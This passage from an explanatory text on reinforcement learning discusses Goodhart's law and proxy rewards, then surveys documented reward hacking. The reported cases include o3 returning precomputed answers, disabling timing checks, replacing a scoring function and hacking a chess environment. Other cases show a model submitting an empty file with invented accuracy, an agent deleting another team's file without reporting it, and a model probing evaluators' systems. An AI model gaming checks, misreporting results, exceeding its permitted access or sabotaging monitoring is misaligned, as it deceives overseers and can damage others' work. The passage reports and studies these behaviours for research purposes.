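In practice, an agent that is losing plasticity takes longer to recover after each change, even when the changes are no larger. Suppose the courier agent needs 2 days to recover from one bridge closure, then 3, 5 and 9 days for later closures that lengthen trips by the same amount. Recording recovery times, as Run and Ding suggest, would reveal this pattern.

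Slow recovery can have other causes, which the firm can tell apart by experimenting on copies of the agent in a simulator.

| Test | Result | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the original amount of exploration | The copy recovers quickly | The agent had stopped exploring |
| Train a fresh network on the same new conditions | It learns faster than the old one | Loss of plasticity |
| Train a fresh network on the same new conditions | It is just as slow | The new conditions are hard to learn, or data are scarce |
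| Bring back an earlier condition | The copy starts far below its former level | Forgetting |

The fresh network needs the same exploration settings as the old one, or the comparison will mix up the first two problems. It also needs enough time to train, since some of the old network's knowledge may still apply and give it a head start. The firm should therefore compare how long each network takes to reach a good level and how good its final policy is.

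## Choosing a reward: why a proxy can fail under stronger optimisation

An agent that keeps its ability to learn also keeps getting better at maximising its proxy reward. That helps people only while the proxy tracks the true objective, and many proxies do so early in training but not later. A measure becomes less reliable once people or programs are rewarded for raising it, a problem usually called Goodhart's law. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trace the law's modern form to 1996, though the economist Charles Goodhart had made the underlying point about British monetary policy in 1975. Exam marks, for example, are a decent guide to what pupils understand until the pupils have strong reasons to raise their marks in ways other than learning the material.

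### An incomplete objective and an outdated one

Suppose the invented courier firm has ten units of effort to split between speed (a) and care (b). The true value to customers is √a + √b, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. The proxy counts only speed. The last column shows the true value if customers later value care twice as much.

| Split (speed, care) | Proxy | True value, √a + √b | Later true value, √a + 2√b |
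|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 8) | 2 | 4.24 | 7.07 |
| (5, 5) | 5 | 4.47 | 6.71 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

At (2, 8), shifting a little effort to speed gains about 0.35 per unit and loses about 0.18 through reduced care, so the proxy and the true value both rise. At (5, 5) the gain and the loss are equal, and beyond that the loss is larger. The proxy rises by the same amount with every unit shifted, so it doesn't show where the true value starts to fall.

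When customers change their minds, the best split becomes (2, 8), which is where the agent started. A firm that had optimised the old objective perfectly would be at (5, 5) and lose about 5% of the value now available. A firm that had optimised speed alone would lose about 55%. Here, optimising the incomplete objective loses far more value than optimising the outdated one, but the order would reverse if customers had instead come to value speed three times as much as care. The best split would then be (9, 1), and the old best split would lose 11%, compared with 5% for the speed-only split.

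### Omitted attributes that share a resource

The collapse of care follows from a general result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). The paper models a world with several attributes that a person values, all drawing on a limited resource, and a proxy that counts only some of them. If the agent's optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because otherwise the agent could still give up some of it to increase an attribute the proxy counts.

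The size of the loss depends on how low the omitted attribute can fall. In the courier example, care can't fall below zero, so the loss stops at 3.16. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give the exact condition under which the loss has no limit. For any level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach it must be bounded, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Then, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimisation eventually takes utility below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy includes. Diminishing returns and rising costs are enough to produce this condition, given some technical assumptions.

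Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Utility is highest when each attribute is 5, for a total of 20. An optimiser that maximises only revenue and engagement raises each to about 7.1 and leaves the other two at zero, for a total of about 14.1. Optimising any other pair of attributes gives the same total.

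The theorem applies only when the attributes compete. If better route planning makes deliveries both faster and gentler, leaving care out of the reward may do no harm until the firm runs out of such improvements. To check for this problem, a designer can list what the reward omits and ask which items the agent could sacrifice for a higher score.

Completing the list is rarely possible. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions to employment contracts, which routinely leave things out because some terms cost too much to write or enforce, and recommends designing for a gap that will never fully close. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two measures help in their model. The agent can hold the omitted attributes constant, or people can keep changing the proxy to cover what currently matters most. For the courier firm, rewarding speed alone is right between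 (2, 8) and (5, 5) and wrong after that. (A later section covers such revisions.)

### Proxies that no policy can exploit

One might hope for a proxy that stays safe under any amount of optimisation. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show how demanding that is. They call two reward functions hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

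where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the robot's owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms together. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot's policy is a definite list of rooms.

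That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic with probability one half earns 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in an MDP with finitely many states and actions, two rewards are unhackable over the set of all randomised policies only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The same limit applies when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered.

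For any finite set of policies in which at least two behave differently, however, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. If the invented firm is choosing among five fixed dispatch plans, it can compare all ten pairs. It can't compare every pair of policies that a neural network can represent, because there are infinitely many.

The theorem shows that hacking is possible, not that it will happen. Training would never find many of the policies that make a pair hackable, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser one. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and hacking occurs if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy, a condition that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to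 Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states formally. Whether the speed-only split counts as hacking therefore depends on the reference policy. Assuming the correlation holds, it counts for a firm that started at (2, 8), because 3.16 is below 4.24, but not for a firm that started at (0, 10), which is also worth 3.16.

### The geometry of a wrong turn

In the effort example, diminishing returns caused the fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows that the same rise and fall can occur when every reward is a plain sum. The paper describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The possible policies fill a shape with flat faces, and each reward function points in one direction through it. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction from the interior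 raises both. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

Suppose the couriers start by splitting their time equally between the centre, the suburbs and waiting. The proxy assigns 2 to time in the centre and 1 to time in the suburbs, while the true values are 1 and 2.

| Stage | Centre | Suburbs | Waiting | Proxy | True value |
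|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Turn | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| End | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

At first, the fastest way to raise the proxy is to turn waiting time into work in the centre, which customers also value. Once no waiting time is left, any extra time in the centre has to come from time spent working in the suburbs.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this picture. The designer supplies an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops before the first step whose gain in proxy return per unit of distance is less than sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction. In the courier case, that length is 1.41, and setting θ to the actual angle of 60 degrees gives a threshold of 1.22. The gain per unit of distance is 1.41 before the turn and 0.71 after it, so training stops at the turn.

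The rule is only as reliable as the designer's estimate of θ. A designer who thought the angle was at most 20 degrees would get a threshold of 0.48 and let the agent run to the end. However, if the proxy had been exactly right, stopping at the turn would have given up a sixth of the achievable value.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the idea on small grid worlds, random MDPs and decision trees with randomly drawn rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases. The stopping rule prevented every fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, so it is suitable mainly where a fall would be very harmful.

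John Wentworth, commenting on the team's blog post, also titled *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, objected that the angle θ between the proxy and the true reward misses the central problem. If a proxy is within ε of the true utility everywhere, maximising it loses at most 2ε of true utility. The famous failures come from proxies that are not even roughly right outside familiar conditions, as when a bounty on dead snakes led people to farm snakes. Someone replying in the same discussion conceded part of this. The angle gives equal weight to all states and actions, so two rewards can look close on the behaviour seen so far and still have a large angle between them. The theory is therefore consistent with the snake farms, but a designer can't estimate θ from ordinary operating data alone.

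### Noise, rare errors and stalled learning

The kind of error in a proxy matters as well as its size. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Gao and colleagues show that a gain in the proxy then brings, on average, a true gain equal to the fraction

Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, half of every proxy gain is real. The results are disappointing, but more optimisation never makes them worse.

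Stronger optimisation can fail when the proxy has rare, enormous errors. If the invented firm's app occasionally logs one delivery as a thousand, a search through enough policies will settle on whichever routes trigger the fault. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful as extreme errors become more common relative to extreme true values. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds that the relationship between errors and true values also matters. It constructs a case in which large errors tend to accompany low true values, so maximising the proxy drives the true value towards zero.

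Some errors in a proxy reward do damage without ever leading to hacking, so a designer who looks only for exploits would miss them. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that a bad output can delay learning when its proxy score is above the policy's current average but below the best output's score, because the policy lingers near the bad output.

### What the experiments before 2025 found

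Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine flawed proxy rewards for simulated traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They then made the agents more capable, mostly by enlarging their networks. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, suddenly in four of them.

In one case, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway and was rewarded for high average speed instead of short commuting times. Agents with small networks merged their cars into the traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road. This raised the average speed, since most cars were already on the motorway, but left the waiting passengers stuck. A trend line fitted to the smaller networks' results would not have predicted this change. The proxy and true rewards were negatively correlated, which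 a check could have revealed, but in other cases reward hacking occurred even though the correlation was positive.

The count of five depends on what Pan and colleagues chose as the true objective. In the insulin case, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the "true" objective was the cost of treatment. The more capable agent did worse on the true objective because it kept the patient safer at greater expense, which many patients would not call a failure.

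Gao and colleagues measured the effect of optimisation more finely, in language models. Human ratings are expensive, so they let a large reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human judges. Smaller reward models learned from its choices and served as proxies. Gao and colleagues then tracked the large model's score, the "gold" score, as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, reinforcement learning gave

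gold score = d (α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and the curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at a divergence (d²) of about 7, and the gain falls to zero by about 55. Reducing β to 0.4 moves the peak to about 20 and raises it by roughly a third. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they could be optimised much further before the curve peaked. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

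Two of their other findings are relevant to choosing when to stop. A 6-billion-parameter policy reached its peak gold score at almost the same divergence as a 1.2-billion-parameter one, contrary to what Pan and colleagues' results might suggest. Penalising the divergence acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fitted the same curve to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

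### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The gold score has also risen and then fallen with newer kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studies training in which a checklist supplies the reward. On medical questions unlike those in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

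Other proxies never improve the true reward. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model earned reward for surface features such as citations and legal jargon. The proxy climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 over about 15,000 reward calculations, while the true reward stayed near zero. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that the outcome varied between models given the same kind of task. When cheating began, the true reward levelled off in two models and dropped in two others.

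The role of capability now looks more complicated than it did in 2022. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents on tests they can see and on hidden ones. Nearly all of them do well on the visible tests, and the gap between the two scores is smaller for stronger models but never zero. This may differ from what Pan and colleagues found because "capable" means something different in the two studies. A larger network in a traffic simulator is only better at finding high-scoring behaviour, whereas a stronger language model is also better at working out what the programmer wanted.

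An agent also needs a realistic chance of succeeding honestly. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) examines models that stop hacking, solve problems properly for a while and then relapse. Easier problems prevented the relapse in one small model but not in another whose success rate was lower. When the experimenters limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, both models relapsed sooner. In the hypothetical courier example, a firm that sets nearly impossible delivery targets may encourage its agent to look for loopholes.

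Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing policies against language-model judges. With judges that reasoned before giving a verdict, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked near step 130 and a 4-billion-parameter one near step 320, while smaller policies were still close to their best when training ended around step 460. This doesn't directly contradict Gao and colleagues, who measured distance rather than training steps.

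The reasoning judges agreed with the reference more often on a fixed set of stories, yet judges that answered immediately produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. One judge also produced better policies when it was 79.2% accurate than after further training raised its accuracy to 82.3%. Accuracy on existing examples is therefore a poor basis for choosing a reward model.

That conclusion has a weak point, because the reference was itself a learned model that answered immediately. A different judge favoured the immediate-answer policies in only 42 of 80 pairs of stories. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the apparently better policy opened with the same line, which few readers would consider good writing.

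### Deciding how far to optimise

A common safeguard is a fixed limit on how far the policy may move from its starting point, but a limit that works in one system may not work in another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports severe over-optimisation in a model with 2.8 billion parameters at distances that caused no immediate collapse in models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion. Gao and colleagues also warn against comparing distances across methods, because reinforcement learning moves the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

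The limit should also depend on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives that the achievable gain grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence. K should therefore grow with log M. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles the useful divergence but raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. In the paper's experiments, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score for the smallest proxy. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so this result is only weak evidence for the square root. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and used another model's labels, so they did not test the rule on actual policy training or human judgments.

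Forecasting reward hacking before training starts may help. *SimHack* (2026) predicts when detectable hacking will begin, and its forecasts captured shifts that came with changes in model size, learning rate and prompt order. It is better at ranking the risk of different training plans than at reproducing a run in detail. Even with a good forecast, reducing the optimisation pressure on an unreliable reward does not make the reward reliable, as the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out.

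The most direct check is to measure the true objective separately on a small sample and stop training when it falls while the proxy rises. The invented firm could survey customers at each stage of training. Moving from the best split, (5, 5), to (7, 3) lowers the true value by only 2%, a small loss that a survey would probably miss. At (9, 1) the loss is 11% and much easier to detect. Sudden falls like those Pan and colleagues found give less warning, so the firm would need to survey more often whenever it enlarged the agent's network. It would also need to keep surveying after training ends, because the split at which it correctly stopped is no longer the best one once customers value care twice as much.

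## Recognising reward exploitation: the documented cases

A customer survey can show that performance on the true objective is getting worse, but not how the agent keeps raising its proxy reward. To repair the reward, a designer has to know what the agent is exploiting. In the documented cases, agents exploited an incomplete score, a fault in a simulator, a human judge with a limited view, or the program that checked their work.

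### What agents have exploited

The best-known example of an incomplete score comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game on which OpenAI trained an agent in 2016. Players earn points from items along the course, not from finishing it. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, recounts how the boat sped in circles collecting these items instead of completing the race. Anyone watching could see the problem, but the score alone would have suggested that the agent was playing well.

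Recent agents have found similar gaps in office work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a shared store of compiled software. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Free space increased as requested, so someone would find the damage only by also checking the files that should have stayed.

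Simulator faults are different because the reward may be correct. Rogero mentions a virtual body that was meant to learn to walk but instead exploited a simulator bug to scoot along the ground. If the reward measured distance covered, then R was reasonable and the error lay in P, the simulated transitions. Designers can see the odd movement on screen, and they can check for the exploit by testing the behaviour on a real robot or in a second simulator, where it should fail. A footbridge marked as a road on the simulated map could give the invented courier agent a similar exploit.

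A human judge can reward only what they see. In another of Rogero's examples, a digital claw had to grab a ball, and a person watching decided whether it had succeeded. The claw learned to hover in front of the ball, which looked like a grasp from where the observer was watching. A second camera angle would expose this trick. (A later section covers language models that learn to flatter their users, which is a related problem.)

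Language-model agents can also tamper with the test itself, because many of them can read and edit the files around their task. In June 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, described several such cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. In one, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor, and the score depended on the program's speed and on whether its output matched a known answer. o3's program found and returned the answer that the scoring system had already calculated. It also disabled a step needed for accurate timing, so it appeared to run almost instantly. In another case, o3 replaced the scoring function with one that always reported success.

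METR noticed many of these cases because the scores were implausibly high. It then read every run of the affected tasks and found many more attempts to cheat, including some that had failed to raise the score. A designer who investigates only suspiciously high scores will therefore underestimate how often an agent tries to cheat.

Success is itself suspicious when a model is unlikely to have achieved it fairly. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to beat Stockfish, a chess engine too strong for them. o3 hacked the game environment in 88% of its runs and never won fairly. The earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs.

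Such behaviour can also harm outsiders. Rogero reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face and several other victims, apparently to cheat on tests.

### How often agents do it

METR found that o3 exploited the reward in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it did so more than 43 times as often, or in roughly 30% of runs. In one RE-Bench task, every run eventually included a hack. METR suggests that o3 hacked more on RE-Bench because it could see the entire scoring function, but the tasks may also have been harder.

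HCAST caps its scores, so a hack does not stand out by its score. METR had another model read the HCAST transcripts and then reviewed the flagged runs by hand. To compare this method with searching for high scores, METR applied both to an older model's runs on RE-Bench. The monitoring model found four hacks and the score search found three, with two in common. If the methods miss hacks independently, there were about 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 hacks in all, which would mean the monitor missed about a third of them and the score search about half.

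*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested thirteen models from 2024 and 2025 on multi-step tasks such as analysing logs or training a small model and reporting its accuracy. Every task had an honest solution, but the tasks also contained loopholes like those in common public benchmarks. In one run, o3 had to extract certain records from a large log. The honest route takes about eight steps, but o3 found a folder of data meant for the grader and copied the answers in two steps. In another run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the submission checker's code, saw that the checker never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty model file with invented accuracy figures.

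Thaman detected reward exploitation by applying fixed rules to the record of commands and file accesses. A manual check of 100 runs found three false alarms and no missed cases. Exploitation rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

DeepSeek-V3 has the same architecture and pretraining as R1-Zero but hacked in only 0.6% of cases. After pretraining, V3 was trained mainly on supervised examples, whereas R1-Zero was trained directly with reinforcement learning. The gap in hacking rates was similar in all four families of tasks. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can encourage hacking, but it doesn't isolate the cause, because R1-Zero also lacked V3's supervised training.

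Hacking became much more common when a chain of tasks reached its fifth step. The agent could check its own results in the earlier steps, but the fifth depended on hidden data. Thaman thinks the resulting uncertainty made shortcuts more attractive.

Thaman hardened the environment by restricting the agent's access to files, protecting the scoring code, checking each step and randomising intermediate outputs. The hacking rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. These measures remove opportunities to hack, but the experiment doesn't show that any model became less inclined to use those that remain.

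The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models cybersecurity tasks that required finding a hidden string without breaking stated rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that every model tried to cheat in some runs. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems outside the task. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a cheating rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, one of five models in the study, and ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026) gives 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI used a language model to find the attempts and treats its figures as lower bounds.

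A configuration error made one of AISI's tasks impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's systems. A security alert revealed the attempt, which did no damage.

The newest figures, from December 2026, are in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from the security company Gray Swan, which reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1% and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal reports 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

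The uncertainty is large for the models with low rates. For Claude Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. An agent that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, so small differences near the top of the ranking mean little. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too wide for this uncertainty to explain.

### Why rates from different tests are not comparable

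| Test | What counts as hacking or cheating | Reported rates |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Exploiting the scoring code or the task setup | o3: 0.7% on HCAST, roughly 30% on RE-Bench |
| Thaman | Six kinds of exploit, including reading the grader's data | 0% to 13.9% |
| AISI | Attempting anything outside the task's scope or against its rules | 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview |
| Gray Swan | Tampering with the scorer, undermining the goal or crossing a boundary | 0.8% to 62.8% |

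O3's rate of reward exploitation varied widely between tests. It was 0.7% on HCAST, 11.8% in Thaman's benchmark, roughly 30% on RE-Bench and 88% in the chess experiment. METR's figures come from an earlier version of o3, but METR saw similar results with the released one. The chess game offered no realistic way to win honestly, while every task in Thaman's benchmark had an honest solution.

The reported cheating rate also depends on the denominator. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With an ordinary prompt, the models passed in 41.5% of runs but solved the task honestly in only 26.1%. They therefore passed by cheating in 15.4% of all runs, or 37.1% of the passes. Kouremetis's overall measure of the tendency to cheat was 33.0%. An article could quote any of these three figures as "the cheating rate". Earlier audits of similar logs found cheating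 in only 0.3% of one set of logs and 3.4% of the successful runs in another.

Detection methods fail in different ways. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, points out that human inspectors and language-model judges can both be unreliable. Efroni instead plants known loopholes in coding tasks so that a program can detect their use. This makes the count of exploits more reliable, but the program may miss an agent's use of a loophole that nobody planted.

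Comparisons within one test are more reliable, because the models face the same tasks and the same definition of reward exploitation. Even then, a low rate of exploitation applies only to the kind of work tested. The invented courier firm would learn more from simulating a week of dispatching, with its own scoring program and likely loopholes, than from any public ranking.

### Whether more capable models hack more

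Rogero, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit focused on the dangers of advanced AI, found mixed evidence in September 2026 on whether more capable models do more reward hacking. The coding company Cursor reported that they do, except among GPT models. *ImpossibleBench*, which sets tasks with no honest solution, found the same, except among Claude models. *SpecBench* found less hacking by stronger models, and AISI found no clear trend.

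Thaman's figures also show little connection between task success and hacking. Across the thirteen models, the correlation works out at about 0.26, which could easily be chance in so small a group. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 had almost the same success rate, 88.5% and 87.9%, but Opus never hacked and o3 did so in 11.8% of cases. According to AISI, hacking depends on the details of training, including alignment training, as well as on capability.

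Differences in difficulty may explain part of the disagreement. On a fixed set of tasks, a stronger model finds an honest solution more often, so it has less need to cheat. But people also give stronger models harder work. Thaman tested harder versions of each task with the same loopholes, where an honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. All thirteen models hacked more on the harder versions. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the increase for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is small enough that it could be chance. On impossible tasks, there is no honest solution to find, but extra capability can still help a model find a loophole.

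There is less disagreement about how sophisticated the exploits are. Rogero describes a progression from exploits that simple algorithms found by accident to deliberate, multi-step ones. A more capable model could therefore do more damage even if it hacked less often.

### Better aims or better guesses about grading

A low rate like GPT-6.2 Astra's has at least two possible explanations. Training may have brought the model's aims closer to what its users want, or it may have taught the model to recognise what a grader would penalise. Both would produce the same behaviour in a test but could lead to very different behaviour when nobody is grading.

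Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, developed a way to tell the two apart. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking because a reward-seeker behaves well if it believes the grader rewards good behaviour, and a model can hack out of a narrow habit, such as skipping difficult tests, without considering the grader.

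*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same study, gives a simple example. When a user asked for a random odd number, but stray data beside the request indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, the model answered 4.

Such examples are poor measurements, because a model may realise that the hint is a test. The study therefore changed what models believed through further training:

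1. Generate thousands of fictional articles, memos and papers in which the grader rewards one behaviour and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. Generate a second set with the two preferences swapped.
2. Train one copy of the model on each set. The documents describe only what the grader and the leadership prefer, so that the model can't simply imitate an example.
3. Give both copies the same task, and compare how often each shows the behaviour.

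The opposing preferences are necessary because a model that learns only what the grader likes might assume that users like it too, and follow the grader's preference to help them.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of o3 saved during reinforcement learning for capability, without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish the work only by using that tool.

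| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version looked more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader valued honesty, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. An honesty test whose purpose was clear to the model could therefore have ranked the two versions in the wrong order. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern. The model also increasingly followed the grader on neutral coding style choices, although the evidence was mixed in two of the four main coding tests.

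To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please the company's leadership. The measurements usually identified whom each model had been trained to please, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. Højmark and colleagues think that this model had learned its aim weakly. The method might also be biased towards the grader, but a constant bias would not explain why the difference grew during o3's training.

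These results show that a model's good behaviour can depend on its beliefs about grading, so a low hacking rate alone is weak evidence of good aims. They cannot show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is a reward-seeker, because they come from an older model without safety training.

One objection to all of these measurements is that some instructions are ambiguous. When o3 copied answers from the grader's folder in Thaman's test, it broke no stated rule, and a human contractor might have done the same. METR excluded one task from its list because the models might have forgotten a restriction. On some other tasks, o3 consistently judged that its own hacks matched the user's intentions. AISI also suggests that misunderstanding may explain why models often described their cheating as allowed.

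Ambiguity doesn't explain every case. When METR asked o3 whether its trick with the graphics program matched the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. METR paid its human testers for high scores and knows of only one who hacked a task in a similar way, though the testers also had simpler ways to cheat.

Clearer instructions should reduce hacking if ambiguity is the main cause. METR added different instructions to one task and ran o3 20 times with each.

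| Addition to the prompt | Runs with a plan to hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will support Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With so few runs, the differences between these rates could be chance, but none of the additions came close to stopping the behaviour.

Kouremetis had more success with a strict prompt that listed forbidden actions. It cut the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, although eight of the 22 models still passed some tasks by cheating. This seems to support the ambiguity explanation, but the prompt also warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, and a reward-seeker would respond to that warning too. The experiment therefore can't show whether the models cheated less because they understood the task better or because they understood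 the grading better.

### Whether learned hacking spreads

Research at Anthropic suggests that reward hacking can be part of a wider change in a model's behaviour, so treating each loophole as a separate fault may not be enough. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that learning to hack greatly increased other misconduct, including deception, disruption of monitoring and sabotage of safety research. According to Rogero, training on human feedback then removed the misconduct from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Checking only casual chats would have missed the remaining misconduct.

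In the same work, the spread was smaller when the training prompts explicitly told the model that hacking was allowed. One possible reason is that a model that hacks with permission learns to follow an unusual instruction rather than to disregard what people want. Rogero notes that researchers do not yet understand well why the method works, and that later tests found gaps in its protection. Anthropic published further research in August 2026. According to Faisal's summary, models that learned to cheat in training later showed more serious misalignment.

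The effect seems to depend on how strongly a model has learned to hack. Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking in two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to hack. On one coding-style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference grew from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had judged that Kimi K2.5 learned the hacking less strongly.

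Reward hacking can spread between agents without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. These agents were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with no earlier submissions to see, where 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen a cheat.

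Labelling a cheat as rejected gave little protection, and most agents still copied it. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated, close to the 33% who cheated with an empty record. The reviewer may therefore have prevented much of the spread, unless these agents would otherwise have cheated less.

If the invented courier firm ran one dispatch agent per district and let the agents share past solutions, the others could copy an agent that learned to mark undelivered orders as complete. Vaid's results suggest that the firm should remove the offending entry from the shared record, since marking it as rejected would still leave the method visible to the other agents.

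## Revising the reward during training

Deleting an exploit from a shared record keeps other agents from copying it, but the reward still favours it. To fix that, the designers have to change the reward, and so they move the objective themselves. They may also have to change it because people's standards shift, as when the invented courier firm's customers come to prefer reliability to speed. Learned rewards may also need revising, because a reward model learns from examples of a policy's outputs and becomes less reliable as training leads the policy to produce outputs unlike those examples.

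In each case, the agent learned its values and habits under the old reward. How much of that learning it can keep depends on the kind of revision.

### Adding hints without moving the goal

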